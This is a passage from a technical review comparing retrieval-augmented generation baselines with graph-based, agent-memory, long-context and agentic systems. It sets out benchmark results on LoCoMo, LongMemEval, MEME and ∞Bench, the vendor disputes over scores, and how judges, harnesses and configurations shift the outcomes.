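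Part of these remaining leads may come from extra computation. Plain RAG used about 4,200 tokens per question, FastGraphRAG 16,500 and Microsoft's GraphRAG 326,000. But the length correction may be unfair to graph systems. A system that finds more useful material has good reason to write a longer answer, and the correction gives its competitor a second attempt at the same length.

Han and colleagues found that a newer judge reduces position bias without removing it. They had each judge choose the more comprehensive of two meeting summaries, one from plain RAG and one from local graph search. GPT-4o chose the graph summaries 97% of the time when the pair was shown in one order and 12% in the other, an average of 54%. GPT-5.4 chose them 44% and 12% of the time, an average of 28%. Changing the judge reversed the verdict even after averaging over both orders. Cochran's two judges also disagreed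 about the same answers, so correcting for position doesn't make a single judge's verdict reliable.

Global graph search had one advantage that did not depend on which summary came first. GPT-4o rated its meeting summaries more diverse than plain RAG's in 91% of comparisons in either order, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 57% on average. Both judges rated plain RAG's summaries more comprehensive, and global search also did worse than plain RAG when Han and colleagues compared summaries with human-written references. A reader may want breadth in an overview of a whole archive, but most of these summary tasks were about particular people or events.

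It is unclear how much of LightRAG's fall from 66.7% came from better questions and how much from a less biased judge. Zeng and colleagues changed the questions, the judging procedure and one of the four criteria together, and none of their comparisons of systems changes only the questions. The comparison of LightRAG with itself shows that judging bias alone can create a large lead. HippoRAG lost its lead on MuSiQue because the baseline had a better retriever. The judge and the questions don't explain that loss, since recall needs no judge and the questions were essentially the same. Better questions don't always shrink a gap. On GraphRAG-Bench, the best graph system went from a small deficit to a 10-point lead when the questions moved from single facts to reasoning about novels.

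### Building a better graph

Graph systems can be poorly built too. *AutoRAGTuner* improved HippoRAG by adjusting its settings, and changes to the graph itself can matter much more. In the original HippoRAG experiments, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 as the triple extractor with REBEL, a model built for that task. Average Recall@5 fell from 72.9 to 58.4, partly because REBEL produced half as many triples. ColBERTv2 alone scored 65.6, so the choice of extractor determined whether HippoRAG beat plain retrieval.

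An incomplete graph especially hurts systems that pass on only triples. Han and colleagues found that about a third of HotpotQA answers did not appear as entities in the graph they built. A system that retrieved only triples from it had an F1 score of 25.0. Adding the source text for each triple raised the score to 42.6, compared with 60.0 for plain RAG.

Nishida and colleagues varied three parts of a graph pipeline separately, using questions about biomedical abstracts and encyclopedia articles:

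- **Extraction:** small models that they had trained for the task produced cleaner triples than a prompted large language model, and the answers were more reliable.
- **Community size:** fairly small communities on a single topic worked best. Large ones mixed in unrelated facts, while single triples lacked the context needed to combine facts.
- **Reports:** a fixed template that lists every entity and relation led to more accurate answers than reports written by a language model, which can omit or invent facts.

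Many graph systems use a prompted language model for both extraction and reports, so their published scores may understate what the design can do. But the finding about templates may not apply to broad summaries, because the answers to the test questions were lists of specific entities. The researchers also wrote the questions so that a complete, human-checked graph would contain every answer.

Improving the graph can restore a lead that graph-based retrieval lost when the baseline improved. When Han and colleagues rebuilt the MultiHop-RAG graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the score for local graph search with the 70B reader rose from 71.2% to 75.1%. Comparing each of the two graphs with each of the two versions of plain RAG gives four possible gaps on the same questions.

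| Lead of local graph search, in points | Graph built by GPT-4o-mini | Graph built by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Over plain RAG with ten chunks | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Over plain RAG with more chunks | 0.2 | 4.1 |

The 4.1-point lead may slightly overstate the graph's advantage, because the experimenters gave plain RAG as much text as the default graph returns, and the GPT-4o graph may return more. The improvement also depended on which model answered the questions. With the 8B model, the GPT-4o graph scored 68.7% overall and the default graph scored 69.0%.

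Like RAG pipelines, graph systems have untested combinations of components. Zhou and colleagues recombined parts of existing graph systems, and the new versions often outperformed the best published ones.

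## Agent memory systems against search over the raw history

An agent memory system uses a language model to reorganise a conversation before anyone asks a question, roughly as a graph index does with documents. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she lives in Leeds, and in June that she has moved to York. Mem0, a commercial memory product, uses a model to extract facts from each batch of messages and compare them with related facts in its store. For each new fact, the model then adds it, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. Here it should replace Leeds with York. Zep, a competing product, links people, places and events in a graph and records the period in which each fact was true.

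The plain alternative is to keep the transcript, cut it into dated chunks and search them like any other documents. If the user asks where she lives now, the search should return both her March and June messages, and the model reading them has to work out that the June message is more recent.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) explains that both approaches use many of the same parts, but an agent's memory keeps growing as the agent acts and observes. That difference matters little when the questions are about a finished conversation.

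### The dispute between Mem0, Zep and Letta

The vendors argued about LoCoMo, a benchmark with 10 long conversations and, in its usual version, 1,540 questions. In *Mem0* (April 2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues compared their company's product with Zep, RAG and several other systems. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scores: 66.9% for Mem0, 68.4% for a version of Mem0 with a graph, 66.0% for Zep and 61.0% for the best RAG pipeline, which gave the reader model only two chunks. Giving the reader model the whole conversation scored 72.9%, more than any of the memory systems.

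Zep objected to how Mem0's team had configured Zep's product. In its post *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep reported a score of 75.14% for itself and a 10% lead over Mem0. The 10% appears to be a relative gain over Mem0's graph version, since the difference is 6.7 points. Zep had miscalculated its own score in an earlier version of the post and corrected it. According to Hebb Mind, a rival memory project, Mem0 replied that Zep had misconfigured Mem0.

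Each company was defending a product it sells and reported a lead for that product. Developers of two other memory systems, Nemori and EverMemOS, have also tested Zep.

| Who reported the score | Zep on LoCoMo (%) |
|---|---|
| Nemori's developers | 58.5 |
| Mem0 | 66.0 |
| Zep, 2025 | 75.1 |
| EverMemOS's developers | 81.1 |
| Zep, 2026 | 94.7 |

Product versions and prompts differed between these tests, so the table doesn't show who configured Zep correctly. But the Zep scores from Nemori's, Mem0's and EverMemOS's developers all used GPT-4o-mini as the reader, and they span 22.6 points, much larger than Mem0's 0.9-point lead over Zep in the original paper.

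Zep and Mem0 still disagreed about their scores in 2026. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, while a leaderboard on Mem0's site lists Mem0 at 92.5% and marks Zep's 94.7% as "claimed". Differences this small mean little near the top of LoCoMo. Hebb Mind cites an audit that found about 99 wrong or misattributed reference answers in the benchmark. If all 99 are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 93.6% under a strict grader.

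In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (August 2025), Letta asked whether agents need specialised memory tools at all. Letta builds AI agents, so it has an interest in the outcome. Aktagon's summary of the post, also titled *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2026), reports that Letta's agents scored 74% on LoCoMo using ordinary file operations. That is 5.6 points above the best result for Mem0 in the Mem0 paper, although the two scores come from separate tests. Letta's explanation is that an agent's skill with its tools matters more than the tools themselves. The result fits that explanation, but it is only about a point above the score for reading the whole conversation, so it may reflect the design of LoCoMo more than the abilities of agents.

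### RAW-RAG's results

In October 2026, Bao and colleagues, a group of university researchers, tested search over the raw history with a stronger pipeline called RAW-RAG. It cuts the dated transcript into chunks of 256 tokens with an overlap of 32, and no language model reads the history in advance. For each question, a dense search finds the 128 most similar chunks and a reranker picks the best 15 for the reader model. On most of the benchmarks, the pipeline also expands each chosen chunk to the complete messages it overlaps.

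The comparison covers four benchmarks, including LongMemEval, MEME and MemoryAgentBench. LongMemEval gives each of its 500 questions a separate chat history, MEME asks about facts that change or depend on one another, and MemoryAgentBench combines 14 sources, including documents, labelled examples and conflicting facts. Each benchmark was run with two readers except LongMemEval, which had one, for a total of seven settings. RAW-RAG ranked first among the memory systems in six of them.

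| Benchmark and reader | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | RAW-RAG's lead | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | +0.95 | new run |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | +0.65 | imported |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | +0.13 | imported |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | MemMachine, 37.06 | +2.24 | new run |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | MemMachine, 44.71 | −1.52 | new run |
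| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | +4.48 | new run |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | +5.53 | new run |

The 0.13-point lead on LongMemEval is effectively a tie, because it amounts to about two thirds of one question out of 500. Repeating a run can change a score by more than that. When Bao and colleagues regenerated and regraded all their LoCoMo answers, the questions whose retrieved text had not changed raised the total by 0.28 points. Memora's LongMemEval score also comes from its developers' paper.

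EverMemOS's LoCoMo score is also imported, and it was obtained with different embedding and reranking models from RAW-RAG's 93.70. With the same models as EverMemOS, RAW-RAG scored 94.55, which increases its lead from 0.65 points to 1.5.

The two largest leads come mostly from one part of MemoryAgentBench, which presents numbered facts, some contradicting earlier ones, and asks questions that must be answered from the newest. RAW-RAG beat Memora there by 14 points with GPT-4o-mini and 20 with DeepSeek. Its average leads over the other three parts were only 1.3 and 0.7 points. Bao and colleagues indexed each numbered fact as its own chunk instead of using 256-token chunks. This is sensible, but it suits the task unusually well.

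RAW-RAG's measured lead also depends on the rival's configuration. An earlier hosted version of Mem0 scored 45.27 on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini, while the local version in the main comparison scored 41.28. Using the hosted version would have made Mem0 the strongest rival and cut RAW-RAG's lead from 4.48 points to 3.05.

On LoCoMo, Mem0 either beats RAG easily or loses to it badly, depending on the RAG pipeline. The scores below all come from GPT-4o-mini with short answers, but from separate tests.

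| RAG pipeline | RAG | Mem0 | Mem0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori's developers: 4,096-token chunks | 30.2 | 61.3 | +31.1 |
| Mem0's developers: 256-token chunks, two passed on | 61.0 | 66.9 | +5.9 |
| RAW-RAG: 256-token chunks, reranked, 15 passed on | 85.8 | 66.9 (imported) | −18.9 |

### Which parts of RAW-RAG matter

Bao and colleagues changed RAW-RAG one part at a time on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the reranker lowered the score by 3.92 points, and passing on one passage instead of 15 lowered it by 11.73. Passing on 5 to 60 passages kept the score within 1.3 points of the default, but passing on 120 lowered it by 14.57. Varying the chunk size from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference, though this test left the numbered facts as they were.

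These losses are large enough to change the ranking. Without the reranker, RAW-RAG would have led Memora by only 0.56 points. If it had retrieved only one passage, it would have come fourth of eight, and a memory developer using that baseline could have truthfully reported that three memory systems beat RAG.

Adding typical memory operations to RAW-RAG lowered its score. Linking related chunks in a graph lowered it by 5.78 points, adding a model-written summary to each chunk by 5.81, and replacing the chunks with extracted facts by 19.62. But the last test gave the reader far less text, because each fact had at most 28 words and the pipeline still passed on only 15 items. It also broke up the labelled examples that some questions depend on. The loss is therefore evidence against this way of extracting facts, and a version that passed on 100 facts might do much better.

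Mem0's updates and deletions seem to add little to its accuracy on LoCoMo. They made up 4.4% of Mem0's 33,902 decisions, and fewer than half of those updates and deletions changed any stored text. When Bao and colleagues turned every update into an addition and ignored every deletion, Mem0's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. Apparently the model answering the questions could usually identify which of two conflicting facts was current.

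### Finding evidence and using it

Raw search could win because it finds more of the evidence or because readers make better use of original text. To separate these, Bao and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains enough evidence, and utilisation, the share of those questions that the reader answers correctly. For RAW-RAG on MemoryAgentBench, the figures are

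coverage: 938 / 2,071 = 45.3%

utilisation: 792 / 938 = 84.4%.

Across seven systems, coverage ranged from 19% to 45%, while utilisation ranged only from 80% to 90%. RAW-RAG had the highest coverage but middling utilisation, so its advantage on this benchmark came from finding more evidence.

Utilisation is harder to compare between systems because each system's figure is based on a different set of questions. MemU had the lowest coverage and nearly the highest utilisation, perhaps because it found evidence mainly for easy questions.

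On MEME, RAW-RAG's higher coverage did not fully make up for its lower utilisation. RAW-RAG retrieved enough evidence for 907 of 1,188 questions, compared with 836 for MemMachine, but the reader answered 669 questions correctly with RAW-RAG and 691 with MemMachine.

MemMachine keeps the original messages alongside its extracted facts, so it isn't a clean comparison for raw search. In another test on MEME, Bao and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the most useful items from everything each system had stored. RAW-RAG and MemMachine both scored about 57.5%, close to the 61.6% for the original sessions. Systems that store only rewritten text scored lower. This suggests that rewriting loses information that better retrieval can't recover, although differences in how the systems presented their text to the reader may also have affected the scores.

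### Where raw search lost

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader, MemMachine beat RAW-RAG on MEME by 1.52 points, but giving the reader the full history scored 63.17%, far above both. The gap was largest on questions where one change causes another. For example, a user might say that she always joins the gym nearest her home, and later that she has moved. A search for her gym may find the old gym but miss the rule or the move. The reader answered 48% of these questions correctly with the full history, 7% with MemMachine and 4% with RAW-RAG.

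Full context needs a capable reader, though. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 29.31% on MEME, 10 points below RAW-RAG.

RAW-RAG also came third of seven on PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers that Bao and colleagues report separately from the seven main settings. It scored 49.6%, behind EverMemOS at 53.3% and MemOS at 50.7%. Both systems build a profile of the user, which may help when a question depends on a preference the user never stated outright.

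Raw search is much faster to set up but can be slower to query. On ten MEME histories, RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to prepare its index and Mem0 took 4,025. RAW-RAG then spent 256 seconds searching for 110 questions, while Mem0 spent 118. At those rates, Mem0's faster searches would make up for its longer preparation after about 3,200 questions on the same ten histories.

### Memory benefit and memory tax

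*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models, which gave 99 results. Its RAG baseline combines BM25 with dense search and reranks the retrieved passages. In a two-round version, the model checks whether the first passages are enough and, if not, searches once more.

Memory systems scored higher than one-round RAG in 22 of the 99 results, tied in two and scored lower in 75. Adding a second search round to RAG reduced the memory systems' wins to nine, and they scored lower in the other 90.

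Average scores hide the fact that the two approaches solve different questions. He and colleagues compared each memory system with one-round RAG question by question. Memory benefit is the share of questions that memory answers correctly and RAG doesn't, and memory tax is the share that RAG answers correctly and memory doesn't. The difference between the two is the gap:

memory's score − RAG's score = benefit − tax.

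On LongMemEval with the model Qwen3.6-27B, SimpleMem scored 73.6% and RAG scored 77.6%. Out of 500 questions, SimpleMem missed 60 that RAG answered correctly (a 12.0% tax). The scores therefore imply that it correctly answered 40 that RAG missed (an 8.0% benefit).

Some of this tax is unrelated to memory. Two RAG pipelines with different chunk sizes would each solve some questions the other misses, and this accounting would also count those differences as benefit and tax.

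He and colleagues found two main reasons memory systems fail on a question. The first is that the system drops or distorts the evidence when it builds the store. Annotators traced 500 messages into the systems' stores and found that MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of them in full, compared with 72.6% for Memory-R2. The second reason is that the system keeps the evidence but makes it harder to find by scattering it over several records, mixing it with unrelated facts or rewording it.

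Searching the original history alongside the memory recovered much of the loss. On LongMemEval, it raised SimpleMem from 73.6% to 82.8%, which is 5.2 points above one-round RAG. Mem-T reached 80.0%, but MemoryOS stayed below RAG at 76.4%. On PersonaMem-v2, all three combinations beat one-round RAG, by 2.2 to 6.2 points. A memory system that scores below RAG on its own can therefore still be worth adding to it, although part of the gain may come from searching two stores instead of one.

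### Were the memory systems fairly configured?

He and colleagues gave every system the same answering model, embedding model and judge. For most systems, they also adjusted the number of items retrieved so that the model saw at least as large a share of the memory store as it saw of the transcript with one-round RAG. These controls matter because 90 losses in 99 would mean little if the experimenters had tuned RAG and left the memory systems on poor settings.

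Most of these changes helped the memory systems on LongMemEval. A-Mem's score rose from 73% to 84% when it retrieved 15 items instead of five, and HippoRAG 2's rose from 68.2% to 78.2% with ten instead of five. Turning on a reranking step that is off by default in MemOS raised its score from 45.6% to 76.6%. Comparing RAG with the memory systems at their default settings would have made them look much worse.

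In one of the exceptions, SimpleMem scored 37.5% on PersonaMem-v2 with the smallest model and its default setting, but 34.7% after the adjustment. Using the default would have turned one of the 90 losses into a win.

Comparing systems at the same percentage of their stores may also disadvantage those that compress. Two percent of a 100,000-token transcript is 2,000 tokens, but 2% of a memory store that condenses it to 20,000 tokens is 400. He and colleagues say they did not intend to equalise the amount of text, and their rule sets a minimum that some systems exceeded. A test with equal numbers of tokens would still be useful for the systems that compress most.

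They also checked the baseline by changing its chunking, search method, embedding model and reranker one at a time. Most variants scored within a few points of the default. On MINT-Eval, a benchmark with many similar and easily confused items, the default scored 28.6% with Qwen3.6-27B, while none of the 12 variants scored above 26.3%. Luck may explain part of the default's score there, but lowering the baseline's score by two points would reverse few of the 90 losses.

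MINT-Eval also produced the clearest wins for memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem-T scored 38.4% and PlugMem 37.8%, against 34.5% for two-round RAG. Simply including as much of the history as would fit in the prompt scored 39.7%, slightly more than either memory system.

### Acting on a remembered rule

The questions in all these benchmarks are mainly about the past, but a useful assistant should also apply what it remembers when nobody mentions it. In November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues tested this in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* with a deliberately simple memory system, BRIDGE. It stores blocks of the conversation with a short model-written note on each, retrieves ten blocks by combining BM25 and vector search, and shows them in date order. The notes make it slightly more elaborate than RAW-RAG.

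BRIDGE did about as well as more complex systems on ordinary memory benchmarks. On LongMemEval, it scored 1.4 points below EmergenceMem, which is within the margin of error. That comparison is weak evidence about memory versus RAG, because Emergence AI's *SOTA on LongMemEval with RAG* describes EmergenceMem as also relying largely on RAG techniques. On BEAM, BRIDGE led by 2.5 points across ten abilities but trailed by 1.5 when the event-ordering ability was excluded.

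The researchers then wrote five probes, each with 20 scenarios. In one scenario, a user mentions in an unrelated meeting that every public endpoint of a web service needs a request limit. Much later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The answer passes only if it includes the limit. Other probes demonstrate a rule without stating it, for example through four incidents handled in the same five steps.

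The table gives the percentage of rules, conventions or steps that each system applied. LangMem and Mem0 store separate facts, and Graphiti is the graph engine behind Zep. The last column gives the results for a strong model that had the whole history.

| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
| Avoid a banned method | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
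| Apply a rule over several turns | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |
| Follow a demonstrated style | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| Follow a demonstrated procedure | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |

LangMem was best at applying stated rules and BRIDGE at following demonstrated patterns. A rule such as "limit requests" can easily be stored as a separate fact, but when nobody states a procedure, the extractor has no sentence to store. LangMem's average over the five probes is about 10 points higher, but three of the five test stated rules. If the two kinds of task counted equally, its lead would be about 2 points, which is far too small to matter with 20 scenarios per probe.

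BRIDGE failed on stated rules because the reader did not follow them, not because retrieval missed them. BRIDGE retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios of the first probe, and in 12 of its 13 failures the reader was given the user's original words. Liu and colleagues therefore added a step that picks out standing rules from the retrieved notes and lists them at the top of the prompt. In a new run, this raised BRIDGE's score from 52.6% to 94.7%. Using the extra step to write a general summary instead lowered the score to 40.0%, so an additional model call alone does not explain the improvement.

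The unmodified system's result changed from 35% to 52.6% between runs of these small tests, but listing the rules had a much larger effect. This also means that coverage, as Bao and colleagues measure it, would not have detected the problem.

LangMem did not get the extra step, so we can't conclude from the 94.7% that BRIDGE is the better design for rules. LangMem's advantage also disappeared when Liu and colleagues added more unrelated sessions and then sessions on topics close to the rule. Its score fell from 83% to 43%, while BRIDGE's rose from 39% to 44%. BRIDGE kept its lead on demonstrated procedures at every level of difficulty.

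## Long-context, multi-stage and agentic systems against single-pass retrieval

On several of the memory benchmarks, a model given the whole history did better than one given search results or extracted memories. Researchers had already made the same comparison with novels, articles and meeting transcripts. Three studies published within a year of each other, in 2023 and 2024, reached different conclusions.

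### Retrieval or the whole text, 2023–2024

Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*, found that retrieval with a short context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) scored about the same as reading documents directly with a longer one. Their main model, Llama2-70B, originally had a window of about 4,000 tokens. Given the five most similar 300-word chunks, it averaged 36.0 over seven datasets. With its window extended to 16,000 tokens and no retrieval, it averaged 36.8. With a 32,000-token window, it averaged 39.6 with retrieval and 37.4 without. But documents in one dataset averaged 85,000 tokens, so even the 32,000-token window held less than half of a book of that length.

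*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Zhuowan Li et al., 2024) used much stronger readers and almost the same retrieval, which also passed on five chunks of 300 words, most similar first. Over nine datasets, direct reading beat retrieval by 49.7 to 37.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 48.7 to 32.6 with GPT-4o. Two of the datasets used novels of about 150,000 words, so on those the retrieval system had to answer from roughly 1% of the text.

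They also varied the number of retrieved chunks, using Gemini and the seven datasets with shorter documents. Direct reading scored 7.6 points higher than retrieval with five chunks, 4.3 higher with ten and 1.5 higher with 50. At 50 chunks, retrieval used 95% as many tokens as direct reading, so it saved few tokens. With 100 chunks, it used as many tokens as the full text but still scored 1.4 points lower. The model was reading nearly the same words in a shuffled order, which may explain the remaining difference.

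Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024, *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*) put the retrieved chunks back into document order. They used Llama 3.1 70B as the reader and chunks of 128 tokens. On questions about novels, the model scored 38.4 with 16,000 tokens of retrieved text in similarity order and 44.4 with 16,000 tokens in document order. It scored 34.3 when it read the novels directly, without retrieval. Its best score with retrieval was 47.3, with 48,000 tokens.

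| Study | Reader | Retrieved text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Llama2-70B | 5 × 300 words, similarity order | About equal, or retrieval slightly ahead |
| Zhuowan Li and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 5 × 300 words, similarity order | Direct reading well ahead |
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 16,000–48,000 tokens, document order | Retrieval ahead |

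The last conclusion is weaker than it looks because Llama's context window probably cut off a large part of each book. Llama received an average of 117,000 tokens when it read directly, while Gemini received 196,000 for the same novels. Llama with retrieval still scored 4.2 points higher than Gemini's direct reading, which scored 43.1 in the earlier study. But this compares two different models, and Yu and colleagues report the best result from several retrieval budgets.

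The wording of a question could also reverse the result. Zhuowan Li and colleagues hid a passkey in irrelevant text and asked Gemini for it. Retrieval scored 80% and direct reading 65%. When they instead asked for "the special token hidden inside the texts", retrieval fell to 5% and direct reading scored 69%.

All of these reader models are now several generations old, so none of the three findings should settle a choice made today. Some later work, such as *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), is about choosing between retrieval and direct reading for each question rather than finding which is better overall.

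### Document order against summaries and page lookups

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) asked in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* whether plain retrieval could match more elaborate ways of handling a long document. They tested two systems in which a language model processes the document in advance.

ReadAgent divides the document into pages at natural breaks and writes a short gist of each page. To answer a question, the model reads the gists and chooses up to six pages to read in full. RAPTOR groups related chunks and summarises each group, then repeats this with the summaries to build a tree. Its search can return original chunks, summaries from any level, or both.

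The plain system uses chunks of up to 100 tokens and a small embedding model. It adds the chunks most similar to the query until it reaches a token budget. One version leaves them in similarity order, while the other, DOS RAG (for "document's original structure"), sorts them back into document order.

Plain retrieval in similarity order is RAPTOR without the summaries, and it is also DOS RAG without the final sort. Comparing it with RAPTOR therefore measures the effect of the summaries, and comparing it with DOS RAG measures the effect of the order.

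The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 229 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, whose documents average 184,000 tokens. GPT-4o was the reader.

| Token budget | RAPTOR | Plain, similarity order | DOS RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 20,000 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 30,000 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

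At 30,000 tokens, DOS RAG led RAPTOR by 8.1 points. The order of the chunks accounts for 5.3 of those points and the absence of summaries for 2.8. Without the middle column, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the summaries. None of the systems combined summaries with document order. RAPTOR might also have gained from sorting, although a summary of scattered chunks has no obvious place in the sequence.

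Order made no difference at 1,500 tokens, probably because 15 or so short pieces of a long book are disconnected however they are arranged.

ReadAgent ran with its default settings rather than at matched token budgets. It used an average of 86,000 tokens per question and scored 90.3%, while DOS RAG reached 90.0% with 10,000 tokens. DOS RAG later led by 2.8 points, but that is only six or seven questions, so the saving in tokens is much clearer than any difference in accuracy. On NarrativeQA, which had over 10,000 questions, DOS RAG again matched ReadAgent with less than a third of the tokens.

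The size of the gap also depended on the reader. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, DOS RAG scored 84.1% on ∞Bench with 10,000 tokens, nearly eight points above ReadAgent's 76.2%. With the stronger reader, the gap was almost zero. DOS RAG's score also peaked at 10,000 tokens with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30,000 for the stronger reader.

With GPT-4o, the full document still scored highest on QuALITY, a benchmark of articles and stories with 2,000 to 8,000 tokens each. The model scored 91.2% with the full document, 90.4% with DOS RAG at an 8,000-token budget and 85.9% with chunks in similarity order. That budget covered almost all of a typical document, so the three prompts contained nearly the same text. Ordering the chunks by similarity instead of by their position in the document lowered the score by about five points. With GPT-4o-mini, DOS RAG and the full document were level.

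These results come from short-answer and multiple-choice questions about one document at a time. Sorting chunks into their original order may help less in a company archive, where the chunks come from many documents with no common order. Laitenberger and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write RAPTOR's summaries even when GPT-4o answered the questions, and a better summariser might have narrowed that gap.

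### Fixed pipelines and agents

ReadAgent lets a model choose which pages to read, and agentic search also lets it choose its queries. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared such an agent with a fixed pipeline that they had strengthened at the same points.

The pipeline first decides whether a question needs a search. It then has a model write a hypothetical answer, searches for text similar to that answer, and reranks the top 20 results. The agent can only search or answer, but it can search any number of times. The tasks were answering general questions, answering financial questions, finding earlier forum posts about the same point of English usage, and finding evidence for or against factual claims.

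The experimenters scored each step separately. The first three rows below give F1 scores for deciding whether to search, and the last two give nDCG@10, here multiplied by 100, for the documents found.

| Step | Plain RAG | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search, finance | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding to search, English usage | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding to search, factual claims | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
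| Rewriting the query, four datasets | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the results, two datasets | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent was slightly better at recognising questions outside a narrow subject such as finance. On factual claims, which can be about any subject, it skipped the search in about half of the cases that needed one.

Most of the agent's average lead in rewriting comes from the general questions, where it scored 7.8 points above the pipeline. On the financial and English-usage questions, the user's original wording worked better than either system's rewriting.

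Reranking helped the pipeline much more than repeated searching helped the agent. The agent searched again only 10% of the time, and on average 53% of the documents it then found were ones it had already found. It also used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that neither design is better overall and suggest giving the agent a reranker. The suggestion is sensible because the agent's worst result against the pipeline on document quality came from lacking one.

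### Grep, vector search and the surrounding software

An agent also depends on its harness, the software that writes its instructions, runs its searches and returns the results. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (May 2026), Sen, Kasturi and colleagues measured how much the harness affects a comparison of two search tools, exact matching with grep and vector search with a reranker. The agents used these tools to answer 116 LongMemEval questions about past conversations.

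Chronos is the researchers' own harness, while Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI come from the companies that make the models. The table shows grep's lead over vector search, in percentage points, for six of the ten combinations tested. In the first and last columns, the harness returned the search results directly to the agent. In the middle column, it saved them to a file that the agent had to open. The last column comes from a second experiment.

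| Model and harness | Results returned directly | Results in a file | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | +9.5 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | +1.7 | −11.2 | +21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | +11.2 | +4.3 | +37.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | +7.8 | +12.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | +17.2 | −12.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | +6.9 | −1.8 | −11.2 |

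In the first experiment, grep won in all ten combinations when the results came back directly. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because many LongMemEval answers depend on exact dates, counts and phrases. When the results went into a file, vector search won in five of the ten. With grep on the same conversations, GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. Changing the harness could also matter more than changing the search tool. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

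The second experiment varied the number of irrelevant conversations. Its largest setting used the full history, as the first experiment did, yet vector search now beat grep in five of nine combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 55.2% with grep in one experiment and 81.9% in the other. With only 116 questions, chance can move a score by several points, but a 27-point gap suggests that something else differed between the experiments.

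The "grep-only" runs in Chronos also included vector search results, because that harness gives the agent 15 of them before it starts. The study is therefore much better evidence that harnesses affect scores than that grep beats vector search.

### BM25 on half a million documents

Grep has no built-in way to rank files by relevance. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out that an agent may therefore search all files as if they were equally promising, so it does more work as the number of irrelevant files grows. According to *GrepSeek* (2026), one such system could take up to an hour per question.

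In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as a collection grows. They used *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a synthetic archive of about 512,000 emails, tickets, chats and other documents from a fictional company. The smallest version contained every document needed to answer the 500 questions, along with misleading documents on the same topics. They then added other documents in stages, so only the amount of background material changed.

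Each score below is the average percentage of required facts in the answers, with zero for any answer that a judge considered wrong overall.

| Collection size, in tokens | BM25 | File-search agent | Dense retrieval | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| 3.0 million | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 |
| 25.6 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 | 53.8 |
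| 155 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| 601 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 | – |

BM25 led the agent by about 20 points only in the largest collection. The agent was ahead in the smallest collections, and at 155 million tokens it trailed by only 4.3 points. BM25's lead over dense retrieval was large throughout, at 16.6 points in the smallest collection and 20.6 in the largest.

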